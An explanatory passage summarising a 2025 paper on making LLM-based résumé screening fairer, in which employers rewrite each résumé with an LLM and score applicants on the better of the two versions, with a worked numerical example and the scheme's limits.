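*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that some applicants have better AI tools than others or know more about using them. Under the paper's scheme, the employer uses an LLM to rewrite every résumé and considers both the submitted version and the rewrite as the applicant's two "tickets".

For example, two equally qualified applicants might each write a résumé that would score 5.6, when the pass mark is 6. One uses a chatbot to improve the résumé and passes with 6.2, while the other submits the original and fails. If the employer also rewrites both résumés and uses the higher of each applicant's submitted and rewritten scores, the second applicant gets 6.2 too. The first gains perhaps 0.1 points, because a chatbot has already polished that résumé. Both applicants now pass, and the gap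 between them shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1.

Less qualified applicants would also benefit from the rewrite, so the employer may have to raise the pass mark. A higher pass mark normally forces honest applicants to manipulate their own résumés to keep up. Here the employer rewrites their résumés for them, so the employer takes on the extra work.

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on real résumés with an open-source screening tool, which is better evidence than theory alone but doesn't show whether employers would hire better people. The scheme also works only for advantages that the employer can reproduce, such as clearer sentences, which a rewrite can give every applicant. If one applicant lists three false skills, the rewritten résumé will probably still contain them, and rewriting an honest rival's résumé won't add them.
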